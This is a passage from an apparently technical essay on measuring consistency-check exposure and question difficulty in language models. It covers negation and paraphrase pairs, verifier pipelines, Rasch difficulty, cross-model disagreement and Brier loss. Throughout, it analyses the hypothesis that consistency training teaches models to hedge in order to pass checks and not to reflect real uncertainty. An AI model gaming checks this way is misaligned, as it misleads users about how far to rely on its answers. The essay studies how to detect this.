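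| Was the treaty a success? | Was the treaty a failure? | Did the treaty achieve its aims? |
| Why did the bridge fail? | Why did the bridge not fail? | What made the bridge collapse? |
| Did the king of France attend the opening of the 2024 Olympics? | Did the king of France miss the opening of the 2024 Olympics? | Was the French king at the opening of the 2024 Olympics? |
| Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030? | Will Russia fail to launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030? | Will Russian cosmonauts land on the Moon before 2030? |

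"Is 9,991 prime?" has a definite answer (no, because 9,991 is 97 × 103), but a "yes" to "Is 9,991 not prime?" is ambiguous. It could mean "yes, it is prime" or "yes, you're right, it isn't". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of how language models answer in several languages, found that the meaning depends on the language. When questions contained a negated adjective of judgment, such as "not good", an average of 97% of the models' answers in English used "yes" to affirm the adjective ("yes, it is good"), compared with 21% in Chinese. Asking "Is 9,991 composite?" avoids the ambiguity. But although a consistency check for this question is easy to write, a developer may never run one, because a few lines of code give the answer.

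A consistency check could pair "Was the treaty a success?" with "Was the treaty a failure?", but a model could sensibly answer no to both because some treaties partly work. "Was the treaty not a success?" covers those treaties but doesn't define success. A treaty can achieve its written aims and still lead to a war, so a model could defensibly answer yes to "Did the treaty achieve its aims?" and no to "Was the treaty a success?" The tester could ask instead whether the signatories stayed at peace for ten years, but that is a different question with its own exposure to consistency checks.

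A why-question can't be checked against its negation. "Why did the bridge not fail?" assumes that the bridge stood, so it doesn't negate "Why did the bridge fail?" Paraphrasing the question as "Why did the bridge collapse?" isn't exact either, since a bridge can crack and close without collapsing. Even with a perfect paraphrase, a model could blame corrosion in one reply and an overloaded lorry in the other, and both could be right. The yes-or-no question of whether corrosion contributed to the failure does have a clean negation, but asking it checks only one possible answer to the original question.

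France has no king, so a model can correctly give a probability of 0 both to "Did the king of France attend the opening?" and to "Did the king of France miss the opening?" Those probabilities should sum to 1 under the consistency check, so the model misses by 1, the largest possible violation, without making a mistake. A model that assumes the king exists in both wordings of a question passes the paraphrase check despite its error. The reply "France has no king" is definite and correct, so a count of hedges shouldn't treat it as declining to answer, even though it is neither a yes nor a no.

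The Moon question comes from Paleka and colleagues and has detailed resolution criteria. The crew must land and return safely, a joint mission counts if Russians are among those who land, and unclear cases resolve as No unless an official body confirms success. A correct negation must reverse every outcome, so unclear cases must resolve as Yes. If the writer copies the last clause unchanged, both questions resolve as No in an unclear case, and a good forecaster's probabilities for the two sum to less than one. The paraphrase omits the safe return. Precise criteria can also conflict with a question's title. Another of their examples asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its criteria accept a landing up to December 31, 2030, so a paraphrase based only on the title would wrongly exclude landings during 2030.

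### How a pipeline generates and verifies related questions

Paleka and colleagues automated most of this work. Their pipeline takes base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles, and from lists of topics. GPT-4o then discards questions that have unclear criteria, have a title that doesn't match the criteria, or aren't about real events. Of more than 500 questions from the two sites, 242 passed.

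Next, GPT-4o writes the related questions, including their criteria, and code works out the dates. A negation or a paraphrase needs only the base question, but most of the other checks combine it with a second or third one. Random combinations can be absurd, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so a language model rates how much sense each combination makes from 0 to 10. The pipeline ranks 2,000 combinations this way and keeps the top 200 for each check.

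A separate call to the model then verifies each set of questions. It rejects a negation pair if the second question's criteria aren't the negation of the first's. The instructions for CONSEQUENCE include an example of a pair that fails because the inference depends on an unstated assumption about the size of the world's population. The first question is whether at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The verifier also rejects a second question that is only a vaguer version of the first.

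### Scoring exposure

Paleka and colleagues use verification to filter generated questions, but the share that passes can also serve as a writability score. A tester generates, say, 20 negations and 20 paraphrases of a question and records how many the verifier accepts. People should check a sample of the verifier's decisions, because a verifier that misclassifies negations will produce a wrong score.

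A second measure of exposure is the number of distinct checks that can be applied to a question. In chess, this number varies by position. Fluri and colleagues could swap the two players' pieces in any position, but they could rotate the board only in positions without pawns or castling, and their forced-move check required exactly one legal move. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them. More checks don't always mean more exposure, since the checks may be insensitive or rarely used.

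The third measure is how often each check ran during training, which can be found only in the developer's logs. The logs should also record which checks accept hedged answers, because only those reward hedging.

Suppose 18 of 20 negations pass for the question "Was Mark Bils born before 1960?" The verifier rejects the other two because they ask whether he was born after 1960, which leaves out 1960 itself. Suppose also that 17 of 20 paraphrases pass, and the other three fail because they ask about "the 1950s", which excludes earlier births. Writability is then 90% for negations and 85% for paraphrases, though with only 20 attempts the true rate for negations could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The question can also enter CONSEQUENCE, since anyone born before 1960 was born before 1970. If no other question makes a sensible partner, these are the only three of the ten checks it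 can enter.

Now suppose the logs cover 1,000 appearances of yes-or-no questions about birth dates. Training put 200 of them into negation pairs, 100 into paraphrase pairs and 50 into CONSEQUENCE pairs. The first two checks have a sharpness of 1. CONSEQUENCE catches a wrong "yes" only if the person was born in 1970 or later, and it never catches a wrong "no". If both of those splits are even, its sharpness is 0.25, and the exposure is

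$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 0.31.$$

If questions about television stations were used in 100 paraphrase pairs per 1,000 appearances and in no other checks, their exposure would be 0.10. The birth question would then be about three times as exposed, almost entirely because of the negation pairs.

These totals assume that the model answers the related question correctly. If it repeats its mistake there, the check finds no violation, so wrong answers could produce far fewer violations than the totals suggest. It also helps to report writability, the number of checks and the logged frequency alongside the total, because the total alone doesn't show which of them differs.

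### What an outsider can score

Someone without the logs can estimate writability by running a similar pipeline, and can count how many published checks a question fits. They can also test for recognizable wording by training a simple classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether its negations will pass verification. If the classifier succeeds, the wording contains a cue that a model could have learned, but may not have.

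An outsider can't tell how often the developer ran each check, on which questions, or whether hedged answers passed. Inferring this from the model's behaviour would be circular, because it would use the hedges to locate the checks that are supposed to explain them.

Writability is therefore only a stand-in for testing, and sometimes a poor one. A developer might test thousands of forecasts and no arithmetic, although both have clean negations. If hedging doesn't rise with writability, training may have used a different set of questions. If it does rise, the cause could be checks or anything else writable questions have in common. Published training details partly solve this problem. Dragonevskiy describes the kinds of pair and the templates, so a reader can tell which forms of question the training covered.

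### What else comes with a clean negation

Questions with clean negations tend to be short and factual and to have only two possible answers, and each of these properties could affect hedging even without a consistency check. The answer format matters most. "Perhaps 50%" can answer a yes-or-no question but not a question that asks for the name of a television station, so hedges near one half can appear only on the yes-or-no question. Models may also abstain more on true-or-false questions for reasons unrelated to checks. Statistical adjustment can remove some of these differences, but only if some short, factual questions were not exposed to checks.

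Comparing questions of the same form gives a cleaner test. Before any consistency training, Dragonevskiy measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of comparison and fact. The model's median violation was zero for capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. A tester can negate all of these questions equally well, so their form can't explain the difference. Dragonevskiy attributes it to the model's uncertainty about mountains and rivers.

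Negation itself also causes errors, even in recent models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences, such as whether someone who will probably come to a party might come. The models were right 71.0% of the time when asked "Is it true that…?" Accuracy fell to 58.4% when they were asked "Is it false that…?" about the same content, and to 29.2% with "Does it not follow that…?"

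Wording had a large effect. Accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. This looks more like a different reading of the question than bad logic, since many English speakers would hear "Is it not correct that…?" as a request for agreement. A consistency check would record a violation in both cases.

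Negation doesn't explain all of the wider drop either. Most of the inferences are valid, so "yes" is usually right for the plain questions and "no" for the negated ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" therefore loses accuracy on the negated questions even if it doesn't miss the negation. Hasan and colleagues found strong tendencies toward both "yes" and "no". They also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and models might do better with it.

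Models show a similar weakness on open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open models did it more often when they were more confident of their original answer.

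*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. Given two possible endings, six open models chose the right one for 92% to 97% of plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a…". Adding the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough to change its choice. Late attention layers kept promoting the familiar answer. Blocking some of those layers in Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%.

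Models can avoid these errors. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Qwen3-8B was almost perfect at judging a claim against an assumption about the same event, whichever of the two contained a negation. Opposites such as "larger" and "smaller" may also be easier for models than negations with "not". *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that accuracy tended to drop when a question asked for the smaller of two things instead of the larger, but the gap shrank in bigger models and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

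A model that overlooks "not" can fail a negation check even when its first answer is right. The exposure formula omits this risk because it counts only wrong commitments. If the pattern that Yoon and colleagues found also holds for yes-or-no questions, the risk is greatest where the model is most confident. Training on negation pairs could then reward hedges even on easy questions. If the developer's negations used "not", an outsider whose negations avoid the word, such as "Was Bils born in 1960 or later?", may underestimate how much training rewarded hedges.

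## What makes a question hard, and how to measure it independently

To show that hedges follow difficulty, a tester needs an estimate of difficulty that doesn't come from the hedges. Otherwise a question would count as hard because the model hedged on it, so every hedge would seem justified.

### Difficulty, uncertainty, chance and ambiguity

Population difficulty is how often a reference group of solvers gets a question wrong. Model uncertainty is how unsure a particular model is of the answer. A question can also involve irreducible chance, which no amount of knowledge removes. Or it can be ambiguous, so that well-informed people read it differently and give different answers. These four properties often occur together, but for any two of them, a question can have one without the other.

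| Question | Do most solvers get it wrong? | Is the model unsure? | Does chance decide it? | Is it ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On which station did *To Serve and Protect* debut? | Yes | No, it names the same station every time | No | No |
| Was Mark Bils born before 1960? | About half, if they guess | Yes | No | No |
| Will this fair coin land heads? | About half | Yes, if it knows the coin is fair | Yes | No |
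| Who was President Bush's vice-president? | No | No, it always assumes the younger Bush | No | Yes |

The station question has high population difficulty and none of the other three properties. The birth question shows model uncertainty without chance or ambiguity, because Bils's birth year is a settled fact and the wording is clear. The coin question involves chance but is not ambiguous. The Bush question is ambiguous because Dick Cheney was vice president under George W. Bush and Dan Quayle under his father. It doesn't involve chance, and plenty of people could name both vice presidents.

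A question that involves chance can still be easy. About half of solvers will be wrong about whether a fair coin lands heads, but hardly anyone will be wrong about the probability that it does. A model can also be fully confident about a random outcome, for example if it treats five tails in a row as a guarantee that the next toss will be heads.

### Why honest hedging follows the model's own uncertainty

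A hedge indicates how far the user should rely on a model's answer, so honest hedging should follow the model's uncertainty, whatever its source. A model that has found and checked a proof needn't hedge just because most mathematicians would have failed to find it, while a model that knows nothing about cricket should hedge on a question that any fan could answer. A fair coin toss justifies a hedge because even a well-informed model can't know how the coin will land. An ambiguous question can justify one too, although answering each reading separately would be more helpful.

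Population difficulty is a stand-in for model uncertainty, and it works to the extent that a model tends to be unsure where other solvers fail. Its advantage is that consistency training can't change how many other people or models solved a question, though it can change the trained model's answers, stated confidence and internal probabilities. Measuring the model's uncertainty directly gets closer to what honest hedging should follow, but it relies on the model whose behaviour is in dispute.

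A model may hedge on a question that most solvers find easy because it has a gap in its knowledge, so the hedge doesn't prove that exposure to consistency checks caused it. An unhedged answer to a hard question isn't suspicious in itself either.

### Error rates in a reference population

The simplest estimate is the share of other solvers who get the question wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, calculate it from a reference population $M$ of language models. To test model $m$ on problem $p$, they leave $m$ out:

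$$\hat{D}_{M \setminus \{m\}}(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ other than } m \text{ that get } p \text{ wrong}}{|M| - 1}.$$

If five of the seven other models fail a question, its difficulty is 5/7, or 0.71. Including the tested model would raise the measured difficulty of the questions it gets wrong. The model's uncertainty would then correlate with difficulty partly because both came from the same answers.

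The reference population was eight open models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 24B, OLMo-2-13B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They answered 500 mathematics problems from HARP and 500 from E2H-AMC, a collection from the American Mathematics Competitions.

This method needs an answer key and enough solvers, and seven is a small number. If half of all comparable models would fail a question, the share that fail among seven chosen at random has a standard error of 0.19. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so seven models carry less information than seven independent ones. If the correlation between one model being right and another being right is 0.3, they carry about as much as $7/(1 + 6 \times 0.3) = 2.5$ independent models.

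Difficulty rankings also depend on which models are used to produce them. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. Across all 35 possible splits, the median correlation was 0.818 on E2H-AMC and 0.463 on HARP, and the 0.519 was near the top of HARP's range of 0.371 to 0.528. After the standard correction for using half as many solvers, the estimated reliability of the full eight-model score is roughly 0.90 on E2H-AMC and 0.63 on HARP, so a comparison of hedging with difficulty would be noticeably noisier on HARP.

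### The Rasch model

Error rates can mislead when different solvers answer different questions, because a question looks easy if only strong solvers attempted it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the solvers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The simplest version is the Rasch model. If solver $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, then

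$$\Pr(j \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the solver's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

Suppose strong models with an ability of 2 answer question A correctly 73% of the time, and weaker models with an ability of 0 answer question B correctly 50% of the time. A is harder, even though its error rate is only 27% and B's is 50%. A success rate of 73% means that A's difficulty is one unit below the strong models' ability, so it is 1, while a success rate of 50% means that B's difficulty equals the weaker models' ability of 0. The weaker models would get A right only 27% of the time. This calculation relies on other questions that both groups answered, because without them the two sets of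 abilities wouldn't be on the same scale.

When every solver answers every question, the Rasch model places the questions on a scale but ranks them in the same order as their error rates do.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to public leaderboard results on six datasets, using 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset. They sorted the questions into ten bins by estimated difficulty and tested them on Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the difficulty estimates also applied to new models.

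Few testers have thousands of models with which to estimate a question's difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly makes that model's result less noisy but doesn't increase the number of distinct models. Leaderboards also contain fewer independent models than entries, since many entries are variants of the same few model families.

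Some questions have no stable difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu used a version of item response theory that estimates both a question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. For 58 of the 100 college mathematics questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the estimated discrimination was zero, so stronger models did no better than weaker ones. The Rasch model assumes the same discrimination for every question and would still give each of these a difficulty. It also can't determine the exact difficulty of a question that every solver fails. The data show only that the difficulty is high, and any exact figure comes from the statistician's prior assumptions.

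### Human solve rates

People can serve as the reference population instead, and unlike models, they haven't been trained by a developer on the consistency check. Large exams already collect the data. For example, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, ENEM, publishes question difficulties estimated from candidates' answers, using a version of item response theory that allows for lucky guesses. For a new question, though, someone has to recruit test-takers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewing newly piloted exam questions can take several months or even a year.

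The bigger problem is that different questions are hard for people and for models. Bao and colleagues found a correlation between the error rates of all eight models and human-derived difficulty labels of 0.354 on HARP (95% confidence interval 0.282 to 0.430) and 0.535 on E2H-AMC (0.467 to 0.598). Human difficulty is related to model difficulty but would be a weak guide to it, particularly on HARP.

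Kordi and colleagues found even weaker links on most of their datasets. However, they compared model difficulty with school grades, expert ratings, answer lengths and numbers of reasoning steps, not with how many people got each question right. Many published difficulty labels have the same limitation. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that such labels, including the five levels of the MATH dataset, mainly reflect how hard a question seems to people.

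*RankLLM* (2026) reports a much better match, with 90% agreement between human judgments and a difficulty score based on 30 models' answers to 35,550 questions. This doesn't overturn the weaker results, because the datasets differ and percentage agreement isn't comparable with a rank correlation. But it suggests that the match depends a lot on which questions are used and how human difficulty is measured.

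### Ratings by language models

Asking a language model how hard a question looks takes seconds and needs no answer key, but the ratings are poor. Wang and colleagues asked models to sort questions from a college admissions test of reading and writing into easy, medium and hard. They scored the ratings by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of the models they asked, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.578. ConvBERT, a small language model they trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, reached 0.625.

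More capable models weren't better raters. GPT-5.4 labelled only 4.6% of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy, perhaps because they were easy for it. On a slightly different set of questions, asking GPT-5 to act as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433.

Comparing difficulty with hedging mostly requires putting the questions in the right order, which a rater could do even if it underestimated the difficulty of every question. GPT-5's first ratings had a kappa of only 0.198, but their rank correlation with the true levels was 0.457. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) reported weaker rank correlations in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10, and their correlations with the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, using the best prompt for each model. All ten rated the questions too easy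 on average, and OpenAI's o3 was off by about three points. The models saw text descriptions instead of diagrams, which probably made their task harder.

Comparing two questions seems easier than rating one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5's pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.404 with true difficulty, against 0.183 for its direct ratings. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into a single scale. It uses the Rasch model's formula, with a second question's difficulty in place of the test-taker's ability.

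Pairwise judgments can also conflict. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) estimates difficulty from how plausible a question's possible answers are. When the researchers had a model compare pairs of candidate answers to a trivia question about a snooker player, many of its preferences were inconsistent with each other.

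A rater may judge a question's difficulty by its form. If it rates short yes-or-no questions as easy, its ratings will follow the same features that make negation checks easy to write. Measured difficulty would then be confounded with exposure to consistency checks, even if the rater had never seen the tested model's answers.

### Disagreement between models

If several good models give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, most of them must be wrong. Their disagreement is therefore a sign that the question is hard, and we can measure it without an answer key.

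Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate disagreement between models from the variation in one model's own answers. They score the similarity in meaning between two answers and calculate

$$A = 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers},$$

$$T = 1 - \text{average similarity between its answers and other models' answers}.$$

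The gap $T - A$ is the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer. For simplicity, give two answers a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A model that always names the same station for *To Serve and Protect* has $A = 0$. If the other models all name different stations, $T = 1$ and the gap is 1, so the model's confident answer may be wrong. On the birth question, a model that answers yes 60% of the time agrees with itself in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of pairs, so $A = 0.48$. If the other models split the same way, $T$ is also 0.48 and the gap is zero.

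Hamidieh and colleagues call $A$ aleatoric uncertainty, a term that often means irreducible randomness. But $A$ measures only how much a model's answers vary, and it is high for the birth question even though the correct answer isn't random.

The researchers tested the method with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. The gap best separated right answers from wrong ones when the model's own answers hardly varied, which is where repeated sampling fails. The other models should be about as capable as the tested one but not near-copies of it, and the researchers found that choosing models from different companies was enough. MIT News reports in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the measure works best on questions with a unique correct answer and may do worse on open-ended tasks.

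Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so disagreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

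Models can also agree often on difficult questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In a smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models from OpenAI and Anthropic got the same six of 46 expert-level science questions wrong, although some of those questions may have been flawed. If every reference model shares a misconception, the question looks easy when difficulty is measured by disagreement, even though an error rate based on an answer key would put it among the hardest.

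The formula also has to change when it is applied to hedges, because $T$ includes the tested model's answers. If that model replies "hard to say" every time, its answers match each other but not the other models' answers. This widens the gap, so the hedge itself makes the question look hard. A tester can avoid this by measuring disagreement only among the other models.

### Forecasts scored after they resolve

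A question about the future has no answer key today, but it may have one later. The tester can record forecasts from people and other models, wait for the outcome, and use their average Brier loss as the measure of difficulty. If an event has a true probability $p$ and a forecaster gives it a probability $f$, the expected loss is

$$(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first part is due to the forecaster's error and the second to chance. A forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has a loss of $0 + 0.25$. A forecast of 0.5 for an event with a true probability of 0.9 has a loss of $0.16 + 0.09$, which is also 0.25. A better-informed forecaster could have improved only on the second forecast.

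A single outcome is weak evidence of a question's difficulty. If an event with a 90% chance fails to happen, a forecaster who correctly said 0.9 loses 0.81, and an ordinary question looks very hard. Averaging over many similar questions reduces this noise but gives a difficulty for the group, not for each question. Comparing forecasters helps separate ignorance from chance. If most of them lose 0.25 on average over a group of questions and one loses 0.10, much of the difficulty came from ignorance. If nobody loses less than 0.25, the cause could be chance or ignorance that they all share.

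The forecasts also have to be made before the outcome is known. A model trained on data that included the result would reproduce it instead of predicting it, and its score would make the question look far easier than it was.

### How well a model's own confidence tracks difficulty

All of these estimates need other solvers or another rater. Bao and colleagues tested whether signals from a single model could replace them by comparing each signal with the error rate among the other reference models.

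Perturbation inconsistency is the share of answer pairs that don't match when a model answers seven rewordings of a problem. On one HARP problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B answered A three times and E twice, and gave no usable answer in the other two replies. The three A's make three matching pairs and the two E's make one, so 17 of the 21 pairs didn't match, an inconsistency of 0.81. The model had answered the original wording correctly, but 75% of the reference models had not.

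The inconsistency score doesn't include the original wording. On an easy HARP problem, Qwen3-8B got the original wrong and all seven rewordings right, so its inconsistency score was zero.

Semantic entropy uses seven answers to the same wording. Another call to a language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and if a share $P_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c P_c \ln P_c.$$

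It is zero when all seven answers agree and 0.68 when they split four to three.

The other signals were solution length, the model's own reports of difficulty or confidence, and three measures based on the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word). Token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, least confidence is one minus the highest probability, and margin uncertainty is one minus the gap between the top two. The table shows each signal's average rank correlation with population difficulty, with signs set so that a positive number means more uncertainty on harder problems.

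| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | Models tested (HARP / E2H-AMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.557 | 4 / 4 |
| Perturbation inconsistency, counting only the most common answer | 0.528 | 0.555 | 4 / 4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 4 / 4 |
| Solution length, original wording | 0.573 | 0.489 | 8 / 8 |
| Solution length, average over rewordings | 0.623 | 0.484 | 4 / 4 |
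| Self-rated difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.466 | 0.390 | 5 / 4 |
| Stated chance of being wrong | 0.386 | 0.293 | 5 / 4 |
| Uncertainty in words, "very sure" to "very unsure" | 0.291 | 0.338 | 5 / 4 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 8 / 8 |
| Least confidence | 0.215 | 0.235 | 8 / 8 |
| Margin uncertainty | 0.196 | 0.213 | 8 / 8 |

Averaging the three token measures over the rewordings raised them slightly, to between 0.23 and 0.29. Different signals come from different sets of models, so small gaps in the table mean little. Broadly, though, a model's behaviour over several answers and the length of its solution are better indicators of difficulty than its token probabilities, with its stated confidence in between.

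Perturbation inconsistency correlated positively with difficulty for every model tested. The weakest correlation was 0.474 on HARP and 0.489 on E2H-AMC, and the strongest was about 0.58 on both. The correlation also held among problems the model had answered correctly, at 0.423 on HARP and 0.550 on E2H-AMC, so inconsistency does more than separate right answers from wrong ones. Among problems the model got wrong, the correlation over both collections was only 0.179.

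Outside mathematics, the link was weaker but still positive. Bao and colleagues tested three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and MMLU, and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.48. These figures are rough because the difficulty measure for each model apparently came from only the other two.

### Why training on a paraphrase check spoils this signal

Perturbation inconsistency is among the best single-model signals of difficulty, but it is also what a paraphrase check measures. If a model answers yes with probability $s$, independently on each rewording, its answers differ on an expected fraction $2s(1-s)$ of pairs of rewordings. A hedge that always passes the check would raise the model's pass rate by the same amount. Training on the check therefore pushes inconsistency towards zero, most strongly where it was highest, even if the model learns nothing about the question.

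Suppose that, before such training, a model answers seven rewordings of the question about Mark Bils with four yeses and three noes. Nine of the 21 pairs agree, so the inconsistency is 12/21, or 0.57. Training could then change its answers in different ways:

- The model always says "perhaps 50%", and the tester counts this as an answer. All 21 pairs agree and the inconsistency is 0. The model now seems to hedge on an easy question, so even an honest hedge would look check-driven.
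- The model always says "perhaps 50%", and the tester counts this as a missing answer. Bao and colleagues treat missing answers as disagreements, so the inconsistency is 1. The question now looks as hard as possible, and the hedge seems justified whatever its cause.
- The model always says yes. The inconsistency is again 0, although the model may be no better informed than before.

The tester could require an unhedged yes or no. This solves the scoring problem in the first two cases but doesn't help in the third. Bao and colleagues didn't train any model on a paraphrase check, so they didn't observe this damage. It follows from how they define the signal, and its size is unknown.

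Semantic entropy is slightly more independent of the consistency check because it compares answers to a single wording. But a model that learns to give the same answer to every rewording will probably also repeat itself when the wording doesn't change. If it gives the same hedge every time, the answers form one group and the entropy is zero. Solution length can change too, since "hard to say" is a short answer, and self-reported confidence is a kind of hedge.

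Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring these signals on a copy of the model saved before the consistency training, since the check can't have changed that copy's answers. Developers usually keep such copies, but outsiders rarely have access to them. The old copy may also lack knowledge that the model picked up later.

### Which estimates stay independent

| Estimate | Needs an answer key? | Uses the tested model's output? | Independent of the check and the hedges? |
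|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate or Rasch difficulty from other models | Yes | No | Yes, if those models weren't trained on similar checks |
| Human solve rates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other forecasters' losses after resolution | Yes, but later | No | Yes, under the same condition for models |
| Disagreement among other models | No | No | Yes, under the same condition |
| Ratings by another model | No | No | Partly, since ratings may depend on the form of the question |
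| Perturbation inconsistency or semantic entropy | No | Yes | No |
| Solution length, token probabilities or self-reports | No | Yes | No |

If the reference models were trained with similar consistency checks, they may hedge on the same exposed questions as the tested model. If the tester then counts "hard to say" as a wrong answer, exposed questions will look harder than they are, and hedges caused by the checks will seem to follow difficulty. When an answer key exists, requiring the reference models to commit to an answer removes most of this problem. Measuring difficulty by disagreement among models is more prone to this bias, because consistency training may also have made each model's forced answers more stable. The reference models also shouldn't include any trained on the tested model's outputs, since those may have learned its hedging patterns.

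Where an answer key exists, error rates from a varied group of models are probably the best measure of difficulty. They reflect what is hard for a model more closely than human solve rates do, and they don't depend on a rater's impression of the wording. Human solve rates are a useful second measure because the models' training doesn't affect them. If both measures give the same result, it is less likely to be due to a poor choice of reference models.

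### When nobody has the answer

Consistency checks are most useful for questions without an answer key, whose difficulty is also the hardest to measure. To estimate it, a tester can consult other solvers, wait for an outcome, or extrapolate from questions with known answers.

Disagreement among other solvers can measure difficulty without an answer key, as long as the tested model isn't far ahead of them. Once it can solve problems that all of them fail, they can no longer rank those problems. Bao and colleagues' data show this on a small scale. The hardest group of E2H-AMC problems contained 33 that neither Gemma-3-12B nor Phi-4-14B could solve, and GPT-5.4 solved a third of them. In the hardest MMLU group, GPT-5.4 solved 7 of the 15 questions that both smaller models had failed. The smaller models' error rate was 100% on all of these questions, so it couldn't be used to predict which ones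 GPT-5.4 would find easy.

Using the best available solver's answers as a substitute answer key has a similar flaw. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this underrated models more accurate than the grader, because the grader marked correct answers as errors whenever its own answer was wrong. A question could then look hard because the tested model got it right and the grader got it wrong.

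Waiting for outcomes avoids this limit, because events can settle a forecast that no solver could have judged. But waiting is slow, and some questions, such as those behind bail decisions, never resolve. The tester also still needs other forecasters to estimate how hard a question was before the event. If the tested model is far better than those forecasters, their losses show what was hard for them but not how much of the remaining uncertainty was chance.

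To extrapolate, the tester finds features that predict difficulty on questions with known answers, then uses them to estimate the difficulty of questions without known answers. But a feature's relationship to difficulty can change between datasets. In Kordi and colleagues' data, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH (0.56) and with easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). A predictor fitted to one of these datasets could be useless on another, or even rate harder questions as easier.

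Training results support the same conclusion. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on questions from one difficulty bin, the models improved most on neighbouring bins and less on more distant ones. Sometimes the training made them worse on distant bins. These experiments tested how well models solve problems, not how well anyone predicts difficulty, so they are only indirect evidence about extrapolation.

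Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number can be very difficult, but multiplying them together to check the answer is quick. Testers can use such problems to grade a model on questions that no other solver can answer, which extends the range of known difficulty upwards. But these problems are mostly in mathematics and programming, so we may learn little from them about legal decisions or long-range forecasts.

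A tester can at least try the extrapolation on questions with known answers, by fitting the predictor without the hardest tenth of them and checking whether it ranks that tenth correctly. A predictor that fails this test shouldn't be trusted on even harder questions. Passing is only limited evidence, because the questions without known answers may be much harder than the ones held out.

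## How to compare the two explanations

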